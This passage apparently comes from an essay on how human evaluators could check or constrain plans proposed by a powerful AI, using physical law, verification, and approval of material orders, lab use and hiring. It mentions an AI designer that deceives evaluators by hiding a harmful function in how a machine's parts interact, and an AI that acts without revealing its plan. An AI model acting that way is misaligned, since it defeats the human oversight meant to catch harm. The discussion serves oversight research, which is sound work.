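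Evaluators can judge a plan more reliably when they test it against well-established physical law. They can dismiss a plan that needs more energy than is available, or one that converts huge amounts of matter without giving off heat. This lets them put limits on a whole class of machines without knowing the design, as Freitas tried to do. But they cannot conclude that a machine is impossible because nobody knows how to build it, as Smalley did when he wrote "never".

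They may also be able to check a plan that they could not have invented, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. HAWK's designers, for example, confirmed an attack that they had failed to find themselves. Yudkowsky denies that people could check the plans that matter most, because an AI would be using facts about the world that people don't know. He compares it to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why cold air came out.

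Molecular machinery falls between the two cases. It would mostly obey known quantum mechanics, so chemists could check individual reactions in a proposed design, and they could insist on building and testing each part separately before anyone assembled the whole. But they couldn't simulate a complete machine with millions of atoms, and a designer that wanted to deceive them could hide a harmful function in how the parts worked together. The air-conditioner comparison fits best where the underlying science is missing. Yudkowsky applies it mainly to the human mind, which an AI might learn to influence in ways nobody understands.

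None of this helps if the AI never shows anyone its plan. Evaluators can still control the steps that many plans would share, such as ordering materials, hiring people, and using laboratories and factories. Even without knowing whether a diamondoid replicator is possible, they can require a person who understands the work to approve each order. Such controls would be most useful against technologies that need a lot of building and testing. They would do little against an attack like the one on HAWK, which needed only a computer.

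Asking the AI what is possible may not settle the matter either, even if it is trying to help. Willison (2026) reproduces some of the prompts Anthropic's researchers used in the HAWK and AES work. One includes the complaint that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". An evaluator who had only asked one of those models whether there was a better attack might have got the wrong answer.
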